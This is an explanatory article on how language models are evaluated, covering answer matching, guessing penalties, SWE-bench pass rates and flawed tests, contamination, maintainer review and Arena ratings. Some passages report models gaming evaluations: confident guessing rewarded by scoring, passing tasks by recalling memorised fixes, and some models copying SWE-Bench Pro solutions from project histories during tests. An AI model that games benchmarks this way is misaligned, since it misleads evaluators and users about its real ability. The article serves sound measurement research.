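In answer matching, the model answers the question in its own words, without being given options. A second model then receives the question, the response and the reference answer, and decides whether the two answers mean the same thing. In Chandak and colleagues' version, the response must contain everything in the reference answer but may be more specific, so "Labrador" matches a reference answer of "dog".

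To compare this with other methods, they needed an independent way to know which answers were right. They used the hardest level of MATH, which also has a multiple-choice version. Qwen2.5-7B gave free-form answers, and they treated the verdicts of Math-Verify, a rule-based checker, as correct.

They measured agreement with Scott's π, a chance-corrected statistic like Cohen's kappa. Unlike kappa, π calculates chance agreement from the average of the two raters' label frequencies. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and a lenient scorer accepts all of those plus 60% of the wrong ones. The scorer agrees with the correct labels on 70% of answers, which gives a kappa of 0.40 and a π of 0.34. For a given level of raw agreement, kappa rises as the two raters' label frequencies move apart, so a lenient scorer would get some credit for its leniency.

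| Scoring method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Choosing the option to which the model gives the highest probability | 0.07 |
| Standard multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Judging each option true or false separately | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-v3 (671 billion parameters) as judge, without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-1.7B (1.7 billion parameters) as matcher, with the reference answer | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-v3 as matcher, with the reference answer | 0.98 |

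The figure for multiple choice is not quite comparable with the last three. The judge and the matchers graded the same responses that Math-Verify did, but for multiple choice the model answered the questions again, and a model sometimes gives different answers to the same question. That variation should produce about as many false positives as false negatives, yet 85% of the multiple-choice errors were false positives, where the model picked the right option for a problem it got wrong without seeing the options.

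Judging each option separately gave an accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but its agreement on individual problems was only 0.43. A scoring method can therefore get a model's average about right while being wrong about which questions the model answered correctly.

A judge without a reference answer has to determine whether a response is correct, which can be almost as hard as solving the problem, even if the judge is unbiased. A matcher has the reference answer, so it only has to recognise whether the two answers are equivalent. This is why a model about one four-hundredth the size of DeepSeek-v3 could do better with the reference answer than DeepSeek-v3 did without it.

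MATH is an easy case, however, because rules can already check most of its answers. Answer matching is more useful where rules can't, so Chandak and colleagues also hand-marked about 1,600 responses from four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-v3. Half the responses were to MMLU-Pro questions and half to GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Two of the researchers did the marking, then kept only the questions that both considered specific enough to answer without options and limited to one correct answer, which left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond.

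On both sets, the best matchers agreed with a human marker about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and Qwen3-4B came close. Judges without the reference answer did worse, and multiple choice did worse still. When DeepSeek-v3 and OpenAI's o4-mini acted as judges, more than 80% of their errors were false positives.

This comparison favours matchers because the people also marked by comparing each response with the reference answer. They had little alternative, given the range of subjects. The result is good evidence that a model can replace people at this task, but not that the reference answers are right.

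### Changes in ranking

Chandak and colleagues compared 17 models under multiple choice and answer matching, and found that multiple choice favored some models more than others. On MMLU-Pro, R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma 3 27B fell considerably when they had to answer freely. On GPQA-Diamond, Llama 4 Scout and WizardLM 2 fell, while several smaller commercial models, such as GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, rose. The researchers suggest that the commercial models rose because companies had tuned them for conversation, which is plausible but untested. Using a different matcher did not significantly change the rankings.

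In 2025, accuracy also fell by more than 20% across models on the GPQA-Diamond questions, and the best model scored only 60%. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests and ranks models, dropped the multiple-choice version from its main index in September 2026 because leading models had saturated it. None of the nine tests in the company's November 2026 index is multiple choice, although it still uses the format in separate tests of languages and images.

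### When answer matching works

Answer matching needs questions that have only one correct answer, apart from paraphrases, and that are specific enough for a model to find that answer without seeing any options. Many multiple-choice questions don't meet these requirements. "Which of the following is correct?" can't be answered without its options, and other questions need the options to show how precise the answer should be.

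Converting an existing benchmark can therefore discard much of it. An automatic filter cut MMLU-Pro from 12,000 questions to 5,500, and the human markers then rejected more than a third of the 800 they sampled from the remainder. Law, psychology and history lost a particularly large share. If the goal is to measure knowledge across all subjects, the converted benchmark covers it less fully than the original did, even though each remaining question measures it better.

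When a question has several distinct correct answers, its author has to list them all as references. Sometimes it is better to test the response directly. If the task is to produce a graph (a network of points and lines) that contains a loop, there are infinitely many correct answers, and a program can check for a loop more easily than it can compare the response with a stored example. Answer matching also works poorly for translations, summaries, proofs and code, which rarely have a single right version.

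The matcher's instructions also need care. Chandak and colleagues allowed a numerical error of up to 1%, so a matcher following their rule would accept 101 when the answer is 100. That tolerance is sensible for a physical measurement but wrong for a counting problem. They also allowed extra possible answers in a response, so a model might score higher by listing several. They did not test whether models could exploit this, but they suggest also reporting a multiple-choice score, so that readers can be suspicious of a model that does well only under answer matching.

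Answer matching cost about as much to run as multiple choice, because the shorter free-form responses saved roughly what the matcher added. Models wrote longer responses under multiple choice, often because they first solved the problem and then went back through the options when their answer wasn't there.

### How right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

With four options, a model that knows nothing scores 25% on average. Blind guesses are almost worthless on free-form questions, but a model still gains by guessing if a wrong answer scores no lower than "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, and a wrong answer or an abstention scores 0. An answer with probability p of being right then scores p points on average, so answering is better than abstaining whenever p is above zero. This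 is true even for someone's birthday, where a random guess is right about once in 365 times.

Two models might each be able to answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. If the first abstains on the other 40, it scores 60%. If the second guesses on all 40 and gets 4 right, it scores 64% and ranks higher, although it gave 36 wrong answers and the first gave none.

A penalty for wrong answers can remove this advantage. If a wrong answer costs λ points, the expected score from answering is

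p − (1 − p)λ,

which is above zero only if p is greater than λ / (1 + λ). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, set λ / (1 + λ) = t and solve for the penalty:

λ = t / (1 − t).

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% confident expects to gain 0.2 points by answering, since 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. At 60% confidence it expects to lose 0.6 points and should abstain, and at exactly 75% it expects to break even. The paper mistakenly gives the penalty for this case as 2, which corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds. With a penalty of 3, the model that guessed in the example above would score 64 − 36 × 3 = −44, and the one that abstained would still score 60.

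The same formula covers the old practice of deducting marks for wrong answers in multiple-choice exams. On a four-option question, setting t to 0.25 gives a penalty of one-third of a point, so a blind guess scores zero on average.

Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the threshold in each question's instructions. Otherwise a model's score will partly depend on whether its usual level of caution suits the penalty. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its marking scale might still favour a made-up answer over an admission of ignorance.

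They also argue that this kind of scoring helps explain why models continue to make things up, because developers optimise models to do well on these tests. The arithmetic shows that the incentive exists but not how much of the behaviour it causes. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, offer some support from training, where right-or-wrong rewards create the same incentive. They report that such rewards often make models' confidence less accurate and increase wrong answers in other subjects. In their alternative, the model states its confidence, and the reward subtracts a Brier score. This score is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). A wrong answer given with 90% confidence has a Brier score of 0.81, and one given with 20% confidence only 0.04. This method rewards honest confidence without requiring a chosen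 threshold. In their experiments it improved both accuracy and calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success.

### A benchmark that penalises wrong answers

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test from Artificial Analysis that applies such a penalty. Its questions ask for short facts in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and the prompt says that abstaining is better than answering wrongly. A matcher marks each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so the penalty is 1 and the threshold is 50%. The test also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of incorrect responses among those marked incorrect, partially correct or not attempted.

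At launch, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, 4.8, with an accuracy of 36%. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that refused every question would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.

Current models are much more knowledgeable, but rankings by accuracy and by net score still differ. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon six points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on net score. Gemini got 58% of the questions right. Claude's hallucination rate of 50% and net score of 48 imply an accuracy of about 65%, so Claude would rank higher on accuracy. On an earlier version of the test, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy was 13 points higher than Gemini 4 Argon's, but its net score was only one point higher, according to Artificial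 Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

In early December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on both accuracy and net score in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, but its lead depends on the penalty for wrong answers. Subtracting a model's net score from its accuracy gives its share of wrong answers, so readers can recalculate the scores for stricter thresholds. All three models took the same version of the test.

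| Model | Accuracy | Net score (t = 0.5) | Recalculated, t = 0.75 | Recalculated, t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 67 | about 43 | about −30 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 54 | about 44 | about 17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 48 | about 13 | about −90 |

At t = 0.75, Fable and Gemini are too close to separate, and at t = 0.9 Gemini is far ahead. Someone choosing a model for work where mistakes do serious harm could therefore reasonably prefer the one that gets fewer answers right. These results don't predict how the models would do on a stricter test, because a model told about a higher penalty might abstain more often.

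Accuracy on this test, too, depends on how often a model guesses as well as on what it knows. Gemini gave no full answer, right or wrong, to more than a third of the questions, and would presumably have got some of them right if the prompt had told it to guess. An evaluator should require an answer to every question to measure how much a model knows, but should allow abstention and penalize wrong answers to measure how far people can rely on its answers.

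The hallucination rate is hard to interpret without also knowing the model's accuracy. A model can achieve a perfect rate by refusing every question, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest rate in early December, at 8%. The rate can also change with a model's settings. Gemini 4 Carbon's was 11% at high reasoning effort and 4% at medium.

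## Pass rate: does the output pass the tests?

Two programs can do the same job without sharing a line, so comparing a model's code with a reference solution reveals little about whether the code works. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tried this comparison on programs from Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. Incorrect programs often resembled the reference solution more closely than correct ones did.

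Running the code is a better check, and developers usually rely on it before they accept a change. Chen and colleagues wrote 164 short programming problems, with an average of 7.7 unit tests each, for a benchmark called HumanEval. A unit test is a small program that runs part of the code on a chosen input and checks the result. An attempt counts towards the pass rate only if it passes every test for its problem.

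### How SWE-bench works

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to real software projects. Its tasks come from GitHub, a site where developers share code. A user reports a fault or requests a feature in an "issue". A developer then proposes a change, called a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the code.

Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. Then they ran those tests with and without the fix, and dropped any task in which no test went from failing to passing. They also dropped tasks with installation errors, which left 2,294 tasks.

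The model receives the text of the issue, which averages 195 words, and the whole codebase as it was before the fix, typically thousands of files. It has to write a patch (a list of edits to the code) without seeing the tests. The scoring program applies the patch and runs two sets of tests:

- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass with the human fix. They check whether the patch resolves the issue.
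- Regression tests pass both before and after the human fix. They check whether the patch has broken something that used to work. The median task has 51 of these.

A task counts as resolved only if every test passes, and the score is the percentage of tasks resolved. Partial credit would be misleading because most tasks have only one fail-to-pass test. If such a task also had 51 regression tests, a patch that changed nothing would pass 51 of the 52 tests, or 98%.

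In 2023 the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of SWE-bench tasks. Some tasks were unfair, so OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks. In August 2024 it released 500 that passed the review as SWE-bench Verified. Scores on this set became standard in announcements of new models, and by early 2026 the best was 80.9%, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

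### Success in one attempt, in any of k, or in all of k

A model can write a working patch on one attempt and a faulty one on the next, so its pass rate depends on how attempts are counted. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt passes, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k independent attempts passes. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts pass.

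To estimate them, an evaluator makes n attempts at a task, where n is at least k, and counts the number that pass, c. Let C(a, b) be the number of ways to choose b things from a, which is zero if b is larger than a. There are C(n, k) ways to pick k of the n attempts. C(n − c, k) of these picks contain only failures, and C(c, k) contain only successes. Therefore

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

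pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k).

The benchmark score is the average over tasks. With ten attempts at one task, of which three pass, the estimates are as follows.

| Measure | Calculation | Estimate | Use of a model that it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 3 / 10 | 0.30 | Someone takes the first output |
| pass@5 | 1 − 21 / 252 | 0.92 | Someone gets five outputs and can tell which of them work |
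| pass^2 | 3 / 45 | 0.07 | The same job comes up twice and has to go right both times |

Chen and colleagues point out that plugging the observed success rate into 1 − (1 − c/n)ᵏ instead gives a biased estimate. Suppose a model solves a task half the time, so its true pass@2 is 0.75, and an evaluator makes two attempts. There will be no successes a quarter of the time, one success half the time and two successes a quarter of the time. The plug-in formula gives 0, 0.75 and 1 for these cases, which averages 0.625. The formula above gives 0, 1 and 1, which averages 0.75. In the ten-attempt example, the plug-in formula would give a pass@5 of 0.83 instead of 0.92.

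Two models with the same pass@1 can be very different to work with. Suppose one model always solves half the tasks and never the others, while another has a 50% chance of solving each task. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. The first also scores 50% on pass@5 and pass^5, but the second scores 97% on pass@5 and 3% on pass^5.

Pass@k overstates what a user gets unless the user can recognise a working output. Chen and colleagues describe it as the result of letting an oracle that knows the tests choose the best of k attempts. One version of Codex solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems in a single attempt and 77.5% when at least one of 100 attempts had to pass. When the researchers instead chose the attempt with the highest average probability per token, without using the tests, the figure was 44.5%. Most of the gain from repeated attempts therefore depended on having the tests. A developer with good tests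 or a mathematician with a proof checker can get that gain, but someone who uses the code without checking it can't.

The best model settings also depend on the measure. For one small Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that pass@1 was highest when the outputs varied little, and pass@100 was highest when they varied a lot. An evaluator who tunes the settings for one measure may lower the model's score on the other.

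Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k for jobs such as customer service, where a company handles the same kind of request many times and nobody picks out the good attempts. In their benchmark, a model talks to a customer played by another model and changes orders or flight bookings in a database. A program then checks whether the final database matches the one state allowed by the company's rules and the customer's wishes, and whether the replies contained the necessary information. OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of retail tasks in a single attempt, but its pass^8 was about 25%.

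If GPT-4o had been 61% likely to pass every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, since 0.61⁸ ≈ 0.02. Its actual pass^8 was much higher, which means that it passed some tasks almost every time and others rarely. A company could therefore give it only the tasks it handles reliably. GPT-4o is an old model, but researchers still use the measure, and *CAST* (2026) scores customer-service agents with it.

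Leaderboards don't always make clear which kind of success they report. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) note that some systems generate several patches and choose one to submit. They recommend watching the score for a single run because it is closer to what users of coding tools experience.

### Tests that reject correct work

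Developers wrote each of SWE-bench's tests to check a particular fix, which they had often discussed at length, so the tests can depend on details of that fix that aren't in the issue. OpenAI's engineers tried to remove such tasks when they made SWE-bench Verified, but they missed many.

OpenAI's February 2026 audit covered 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems.

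- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow, meaning that they enforced details of the implementation that a correct solution didn't need. One task asks pylint's diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The human fix added a function named "get_annotation", and the tests import it by that name, which the issue never gives. A patch that does the same job with a differently named function fails with an import error.
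- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide, meaning that they checked for behaviour that the description left out. One task from SymPy, a mathematics library, comes from a pull request that resolved three issues with a single function. The description covers only one of the three, but the tests cover them all. Models often fixed the fault they knew about and failed because of the other two.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

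The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full 500, and the true share would be higher if any problems that o3 solved reliably are also flawed. If the 82 can't be passed without inside knowledge, a model without that knowledge could score at most about 84%. The best score had risen by only six points in the previous six months, to 80.9%, and the faulty tests could explain much of that slowdown.

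Brand and Denain had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed. They looked at 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five leading systems had solved, judged 14 of those 40 invalid, and extrapolated to the rest. OpenAI's audit deserves more weight because it covered more tasks and used several reviewers for each. But the two estimates differ partly because people disagree about how much a competent engineer should be able to infer from an issue.

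OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with longer tasks in several programming languages. Five months later it withdrew that recommendation too (Ganhotra, 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*). The second audit, described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, covered SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 as suspect. AI agents then investigated each of these, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4%). A parallel review, in which five engineers examined each task, found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's final estimate was about 30%.

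Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the real figure could be higher. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes one person's separate audit of the whole set, which found 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable. "Unsolvable" is narrower than "broken", since OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests were too weak as broken.

The best model on SWE-Bench Pro scored 80.3%. By the lower of OpenAI's two counts, 72.6% of tasks were sound and another 4.1% had tests that were too weak. A model that passed all of those tasks and no others would score 76.7%, so the best model must also have passed some tasks whose tests required unstated details or whose descriptions were misleading. It may have inferred the missing details from the surrounding code, guessed them or remembered them.

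### When models have trained on the solutions

SWE-bench's issues and fixes are public, and AI companies train their models on public code. A model that has seen the fix for an issue can pass the tests by recalling it, so its score no longer measures only the ability to fix unfamiliar bugs. This problem, known as contamination, affects any benchmark with public answers.

Suppose a model has memorized 20% of the fixes well enough to pass and can solve 60% of the remaining tasks without memorization. It will score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 68%, but a company that uses it on private code of similar difficulty should expect about 60%. Nobody can correct the score without knowing what share of the fixes the model has memorized.

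OpenAI looked for signs that models had memorized SWE-bench Verified tasks. It had GPT-5 question OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini reproduced details of the task description and the human-written fix, including line numbers. Claude quoted a comment from the changed code word for word. GPT-5 could see the human-written fix while it asked questions and might have revealed details, but another model checked the strongest examples for such leaks.

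These examples prove that all three models had seen some of the tasks. They don't show how much this raised the scores, since a model that can recite a fix might also have been able to work it out. OpenAI's better evidence on this point is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company's reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called "edit_only", which the issue does not explicitly ask for. While working on it, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django, the web framework involved, had added a parameter of that name in about version 4.1.

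Those 31 problems account for 6.2 percentage points on a 500-problem test. Some of the successes may have been lucky guesses, and memory may also have helped on fair problems, where its effect is harder to see. Still, a six-point advantage is as large as the best models' gain on the benchmark over the preceding six months.

Contamination also worsens the problem of overly narrow tests. Such a test unfairly lowers every model's score when there is no contamination, but models that remember the human fix can pass it when others can't, so the test favours whichever model has seen more of the benchmark.

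There was little sign of this problem at first. Jimenez and colleagues found that most models did about equally well on issues from before and after 2023. But even the best of those models solved fewer than 5% of the tasks in that comparison, so few successes could have come from memory. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study of two sets of short problems, HumanEval and MBPP, in which performance differed by 32% to 62.5% between the problems most and least similar to a model's training data. Some of that difference may arise because the kinds of problem that appear often online are also easier. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) describes a more direct comparison, in which models including OpenAI's o3-mini did worse on issues from outside SWE-bench.

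According to Ganhotra, when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it noted evidence of memorisation next to the model's SWE-Bench Pro score, and Anthropic put a similar footnote in its announcement of Claude Opus 4.7.

Using new tasks is the most reliable remedy. LiveCodeBench, for example, records the date of each coding problem, so evaluators can select those that appeared after a model's training ended. Evaluators can also keep their tasks private, as OpenAI does with GDPval, where experts judge whole pieces of professional work. However, outsiders can't audit private tasks. New tasks also don't help if a model can find the answer during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models copied solutions to SWE-Bench Pro from the projects' own histories.

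### Tests that accept wrong code

Tests can also be too weak. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django, where the task was to change how the program hands a password to a database tool. The new method works only if the password is a string of text, so the human fix converts it to a string first. The original test used only the password "secret", which is already a string, so 25 patches without the conversion passed.

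Yu and colleagues looked for such gaps across SWE-bench Verified by having language models write additional tests in two stages. They first aimed tests at code that the fix affects but the existing tests don't run. Then they generated plausible but wrong patches that passed the tests, and added tests to catch them. They also generated correct alternative patches and loosened any new test that rejected one. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 previously passing patches from the top 30 systems, or 19.8%.

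The leading system's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it fell to fifth place. The second-place system lost only 12 points and moved up to first. False positives inflated some scores more than others, so evaluators could not correct for them by subtracting the same amount from every score.

Other studies give figures from about 8% to 27%. *What's in a Benchmark?* cites a finding that an average of 7.8% of passing patches were wrong across three systems. *UTBoost* (2025) reports 15.7%, or 92 of 584, but only on 26 tasks that its researchers already knew to have weak tests, so the share over all tasks would be much lower. *SWE-Proof* (2026) gives the highest figure, 26.8%, which is the share of passing patches for which its automatic auditor could write a test that the human fix would pass and the model's patch would fail.

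The figures depend on how hard the researchers looked for errors and what they counted as an error. *SWE-Proof* treats the human fix as the standard, so its count may include patches that differ from the fix in ways that don't matter. The Django example is also debatable, because the issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention passwords that aren't strings. A reviewer could reasonably call the new test too broad. Adding tests to catch more wrong patches also risks rejecting more correct ones. Even so, all these studies found wrong patches that pass, and it seems likely that at least one in ten passing patches is wrong.

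### Would maintainers merge the patches?

Maintainers may reject working code, for example because it is hard to read or ignores the project's conventions. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, recruited four active maintainers from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 AI patches for 95 issues and decided whether they would merge each one or ask for changes. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025.

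Maintainers differ in taste, and each may be stricter on some days than others. To allow for this, METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches without identifying them. All 47 had passed the tests, and the projects had merged them years before, but the maintainers accepted only 68%. METR then divided the merge rate for AI patches by 0.68, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would get an adjusted score of 50%.

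After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24.2 percentage points lower under maintainer review than under the tests. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, the two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. METR says that roughly half of the passing patches were not good enough to merge. The adjusted averages imply slightly fewer, about 42%.

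The adjustment is the weakest part of the calculation. With only 47 human patches, the 68% could easily be wrong by 13 points in either direction, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. The gap would be about 16 points at the low end of that range and 30 at the high end. For the gap to disappear, the true rate would have to be about 39%, which is very unlikely. The maintainers might also have recognised some of the human patches, since their projects already contained them. That would have raised the human merge rate and exaggerated the gap.

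The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches worked but were badly written or broke the project's standards. Others damaged unrelated code or did not fix the issue at all. The tests should have caught these last two problems, and their failure to do so fits with what Yu and colleagues found. Rejections for poor quality are different, because the tests were not designed to measure quality.

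The balance between these reasons varied by model. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the overall merge rate hardly improved, but many patches that would have failed the tests now failed only on quality. From Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main improvement was in quality, and a pass rate would not have shown most of that change. GPT-5's code quality was considerably worse than that of Anthropic's models.

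The choice of standard makes an even bigger difference when researchers convert scores into a "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at about 50 minutes using the tests and about 8 minutes using the maintainers' decisions. These estimates are rough because SWE-bench Verified contains few long tasks, but they suggest that forecasts based on time horizons depend heavily on the scoring method.

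In METR's study, the models had a single attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise a patch after review, so the results do not compare AI with people on equal terms. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems, so it does not claim that the models were incapable of writing code that maintainers would accept. It still considers benchmarks useful for comparing models. Merge rates appeared to improve 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this result depended on which models METR included and is too uncertain to rely on.

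The reviews were also somewhat artificial. The issues were old, and the maintainers couldn't run the project's automatic checks, though METR told them the patches had passed tests. METR asked them to overlook missing tests in the patches, which made the standard for AI easier than usual.

The gap may have narrowed, because the study's newest model dates from September 2025 and models have improved a great deal since. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) writes that over the past year AI fixes went from plainly wrong or superficial to roughly right. This is one maintainer's impression of a single project. It is consistent with METR's finding that newer models wrote better code, but it doesn't provide a new figure for the gap.

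Maintainer approval is closer than a test result to what projects want, but it is also an imperfect measure of whether code is good, because merged changes sometimes need fixes later. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Barnett (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by AI agents and 5,044 by people in the same projects over the same period. The odds that a merged change later needed a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents. Developers may give agents different kinds of work, which could account for part of the difference.

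### Why METR found few wrongly rejected patches

METR assumed in its main analysis that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. To check this, METR showed the maintainers 31 such patches on 27 issues, and they would have accepted a patch on only one issue. This looks inconsistent with OpenAI's finding that most of the problems it audited had faulty tests.

Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of problems. OpenAI audited only 138 problems that o3 often failed, and problems with unfair tests are much more likely to be in that group. The 82 flawed problems are 59.4% of the audited problems but 16.4% of the whole benchmark.

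The two studies also counted different things. OpenAI counted flawed problems, while METR counted patches that failed the tests but that a maintainer would have merged. A patch that fails an unfair test can also be wrong or badly written, and a maintainer would then reject it anyway. The maintainers rejected about three in five of the patches that had passed, so they would have rejected many patches on flawed problems too.

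METR's check also covered only 27 issues. One in 27 is 3.7%, but with a sample that small the true rate could be as high as about 19%. METR didn't choose the patches at random, and none came from pylint or SymPy, the projects in OpenAI's two examples. Correcting METR's main results for the 3.7% rate barely changes them.

Faulty tests matter more as models get better. A model that passes 58% of SWE-bench Verified fails 210 problems, and the 82 flawed problems can account for at most 39% of those failures. A model that passes 80% fails only 100 problems, and up to 82 of those could be flawed. Tests that are adequate for measuring a weak model can therefore be nearly useless for distinguishing between two strong ones. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

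### What a pass rate represents

A pass rate is meant to measure functional correctness, which is whether the code does what it should, at least for the behaviour that the tests cover. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (2026) calls this a necessary first step in judging a patch, but not enough on its own. For SWE-bench, "necessary" is too strong, because a correct patch can fail a narrow test.

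The choice of tasks also limits what a pass rate can show. According to Brand and Denain, annotators estimated that an experienced engineer who knew the code could fix 39% of the SWE-bench Verified issues in under 15 minutes and another 52% in under an hour. Amazon classified 87% of the tasks as bug fixes. Almost half come from Django, and half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. A high score is therefore evidence that a model can make small, well-described repairs to popular Python projects. It is much weaker evidence that a model can design new software or work on a company's private code.

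The score also depends on the scaffold, the software that gives a model the tools and instructions it needs to edit files and run commands. Brand and Denain report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 62.3% with one scaffold and 70.2% with another. Two companies that use different scaffolds therefore can't use their scores to compare their models.

Ganhotra proposes that every published score should come with a record of how people audited the benchmark, any unstated requirements in its tests, and what its makers did about leaks. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the developer should report a second score for that part. Outsiders can't calculate that second score for SWE-Bench Pro, because OpenAI published its overall findings without saying which tasks it judged broken.

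An evaluator who wants to know whether a project could use the code needs a score other than pass rate. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page, FrontierCode, from the AI company Cognition, combines hidden tests with maintainers' criteria on things such as style and the project's conventions. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports a false positive rate 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's. The tests check whether the code works, and the criteria cover much of what METR's reviewers objected to in code that had passed.

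## Pairwise preference: which output do people choose?

Pairwise preference is useful for tasks that have no single right answer and no code to test, such as writing a tactful email or an explanation that is easy to follow. People say which of two outputs they would rather have, and an evaluator can turn many such choices into a rating for each model.

### From prompt to vote

The best-known ratings of this kind come from Arena, a website that opened in 2023 as an academic project called Chatbot Arena. It had about 240,000 votes when Chiang, Zheng and colleagues described it in *Chatbot Arena* (2024). It is now a company, and Arena (2026) counted more than 82 million votes by June. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote works like this:

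1. A visitor types any prompt they like.
2. Two models answer side by side, without their names.
3. The visitor votes for one of them, or for "tie" or "both bad".
4. The site reveals the names. Votes cast after that do not count.

Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions. They meet half of the standard that Thomas and colleagues set for a "gold" assessor, who needed the information and also knows the subject, but many of them presumably asked because they didn't know the answer.

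Voters also write the prompts. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 135,634 votes from April to July 2025. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and AI. More than 1,000 were only greetings, and 205 asked how many r's there are in "strawberry". Voters chose a winner 72.5% of the time and otherwise voted for a tie or "both bad".

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes vote filters for over-represented prompts (which remove about 10% of votes), for attempts to make a model reveal its identity (under 4%) and for people whose voting patterns look arbitrary. Since May 2026, Arena has also counted votes from ordinary one-model chats, a tenth of which it converts into comparisons between two random models. Voters in these chats favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena estimates both effects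 and removes them from the ratings.

### From votes to ratings

Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical method for paired comparisons. Each model gets one rating. If model A's rating is d points above model B's, the probability that A wins is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

For a 100-point lead, 10^(−100/400) is about 0.56, so A's expected win rate is 1 / 1.56, or 64%. A 200-point lead gives 76% and a 400-point lead gives 91%. The ratings are the numbers that make the recorded votes most probable, with a tie counting as half a win for each side. Arena gives less weight to pairings that occur often, so popular models don't dominate the result.

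Converting ratings to win rates requires knowing the base of the exponent. LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, written under the site's former name, describes multiplying the fitted coefficients by 400 and adding 1,000. If those coefficients were natural logarithms, a 100-point lead would mean a 56% win rate. Arena's published code uses base 10, as chess ratings do, so the same lead means a 64% win rate.

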